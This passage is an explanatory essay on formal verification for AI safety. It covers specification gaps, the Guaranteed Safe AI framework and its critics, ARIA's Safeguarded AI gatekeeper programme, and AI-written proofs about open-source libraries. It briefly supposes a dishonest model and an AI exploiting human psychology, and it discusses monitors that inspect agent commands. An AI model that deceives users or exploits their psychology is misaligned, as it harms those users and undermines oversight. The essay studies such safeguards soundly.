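The specification gap is the difference between a formula and what people meant by it. It also exists in ordinary programming. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Adding the condition that the output contain the same items as the input rules out that program, and the two conditions together fully specify sorting. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for "harmful" or "honest".

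*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers specification and validation in a separate section from verification. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. A proof can help only with verification.

Even with a good specification, a proof also depends on a model of the system, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal description and the system in use (*Accountable partial understanding*, 2026). The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a failure of that match. Testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs revealed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the lower-level software that runs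 programs written in Lean.

A proof about effects outside the network also needs a model of the world. The ACAS Xu property "never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far from losing vertical separation" concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, but proving that the aircraft never collide requires equations for both aircraft and assumptions about how the pilots respond. For a conversational assistant, that model would have to include its users and the people they deal with.

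### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build that model. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. AI would find the designs and proofs, and people would have to trust only a small program that checks the proofs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its authors, and so is Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. The framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model. A typical guarantee would be

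in the world model W, (probability of harm if the AI acts) − (probability of harm if it does nothing) ≤ p

with harm defined as some set of outcomes in W.

Omohundro later used self-driving cars to explain why one formal model would not be enough. In one of the dangers Omohundro lists, somebody takes control of many vehicles and blocks the roads to extort money. Each car might still obey every traffic rule, and a proof about one car's steering would not cover such an attack. Omohundro therefore asks for formal models at several levels and for manufacturers to publish machine-checkable certificates.

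### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) denies that such world models are available. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a proof about the real world would need data about starting conditions, and Dickson argues that nobody could collect data good enough for a strong guarantee.

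Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA, so a proof that depended on a formal account of the body would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He expects anyone who builds only verified tools to lose out to developers of general AI.

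In reply to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the framework does not promise a failure rate of zero. The specification itself can contain probabilities, as in the inequality above. This corrects a misreading, but it leaves Dickson's main objection standing, because the probabilities are also calculated inside the world model. Suppose that a verifier proves a limit of one in a million, and that there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If harm could be certain in that case, the overall limit is

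0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

or about one in a hundred. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would hardly change this figure, and the 1% is a judgement that nobody has proved.

A model can allow for its own errors by permitting more behaviour than the real system shows. The control loops above did this with a disturbance w of up to 0.1 per step, and an engineer could measure whether a real machine stayed within that bound. The same approach is harder to apply to people. If the model lets users react to a message in every conceivable way, almost any message can lead to a harmful reaction, and the proof fails. If the model excludes some reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's defence of the framework, raises this difficulty by asking for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or even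 a specification that an AI will not exploit it.

Another comment on that post calls the prospect of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible" and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The claim about monitoring is wrong because a proof relative to a world model is conditional, and a monitor can check whether the condition still holds, just as an input check detects when an aircraft has left the range that a proof covers. But a monitor can react only to what its sensors record, and by then the harm may have begun.

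Dickson's objection is much weaker for systems with narrow environments. A processor follows published rules, and engineers can measure the errors in a model of a pendulum. The objection is strongest for general assistants, whose environments include whatever their users choose to do.

### What the programme has produced

The largest test of the framework is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in real industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

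By May 2026 the plan had changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme cancelled its machine-learning branch because general AI models had improved faster than expected. It moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning to tools for modelling and proof, and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

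Ammann cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. Its verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered human-written software for systems with clear security rules. Verified control of power grids, transport and medical devices is still a future goal.

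Tegmark's later work also includes proofs of code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis he supervised, tests ways for AI agents to search for such proofs in Lean. Interest in the software around AI has spread beyond this group. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a June study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI will lower the cost of verification but says that proofs cannot remove every risk.

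### Proofs that AI writes about ordinary software

Formal proofs already take much less effort to write than they used to. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the max-of-K proofs, are among its authors.

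The specifications came from existing tests. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and waiting for it to crash. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point. An automatic step turned these tests into formulas, and Claude then proved

∀b (if b is smaller than 64 MB then the program exits normally on b)

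Exiting normally means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The bound leaves more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs, and fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports proofs totalling about 180 million lines in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

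According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 entry points, inputs below 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most computers use Intel or Arm chips, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs do not carry over to them directly. A program can also exit normally after producing a wrong result. For example, an XML reader that returned an empty document for every file could pass if the test contained no assertion against it.

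Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verifying compiled code has an advantage, because the proof does not assume that the compiler is correct and one model of the processor serves programs in every language. But the models of the processor and of Linux are large, and a mistake in either could invalidate the result. Keles wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Readers used to assume that these properties were worthwhile, because experts had spent years on the proofs and staked their reputations on them. That assumption weakens when AI can produce proofs in bulk.

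Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly distinguish finding bugs from proving correctness. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate a software kit into formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but do not take the exercise as evidence that the rest of the code is right. In their view, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

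### What cheaper proofs change for AI systems

Proofs that take little effort to produce can make the ordinary software around a language model safer. The isolated environment in which an agent runs, the monitor that inspects its commands, the password filter and the server that runs the model are all programs with rules that people can write down. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project that aims to build such a server with machine-checked guarantees. Fast servers use many shortcuts, such as reusing earlier work when two prompts begin alike and processing several users' requests together. Keystone must prove that the server still computes the intended function with all these shortcuts. The specification will have to state how much results can differ because of rounding, since grouping requests can change the order of additions.

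If the project succeeds, users will know that the server runs the model faithfully. As with the password filter, this guarantee does not depend on what the weights have learned, so if the model is dishonest, users will still get dishonest answers.

In these projects, people can say in advance what they want proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and nobody disputes what it means. "Does not crash" means the same for all 123 libraries. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public specification of the format. No comparable specification defines harmless help or honest conversation in terms a program can check.

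AI can draft candidate specifications, but relying on them takes more trust than relying on AI-written proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes the line "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" from ARIA's call for projects. This is true of proofs, because a checker rejects a bad one no matter who wrote it. But the checker will also accept a correct proof of a specification that leaves out the important case, or whose conditions no input can meet. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people examine them for gaps.

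Trained weights pose a separate difficulty, even for properties that are easy to write down. A programmer usually has a reason why a loop never runs past the end of a list, and a proof can follow that reason, which keeps its length roughly in proportion to the length of the code. At 33 lines per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need 2.3 trillion lines, about 13,000 times as many as Claude wrote for the libraries. Computers might one day manage that.

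However, there is no evidence that proofs about weights would stay so short, since noise in the weights ruined some of the shorter proofs even for the tiny max-of-K models. A better AI mathematician might find a short argument that the errors cancel, or discover structure that people have missed. If there is no such structure, even the shortest proof may be almost as long as checking every case. If the claim is false, as it probably is for the password without the filter, a better prover can at most find a counterexample.
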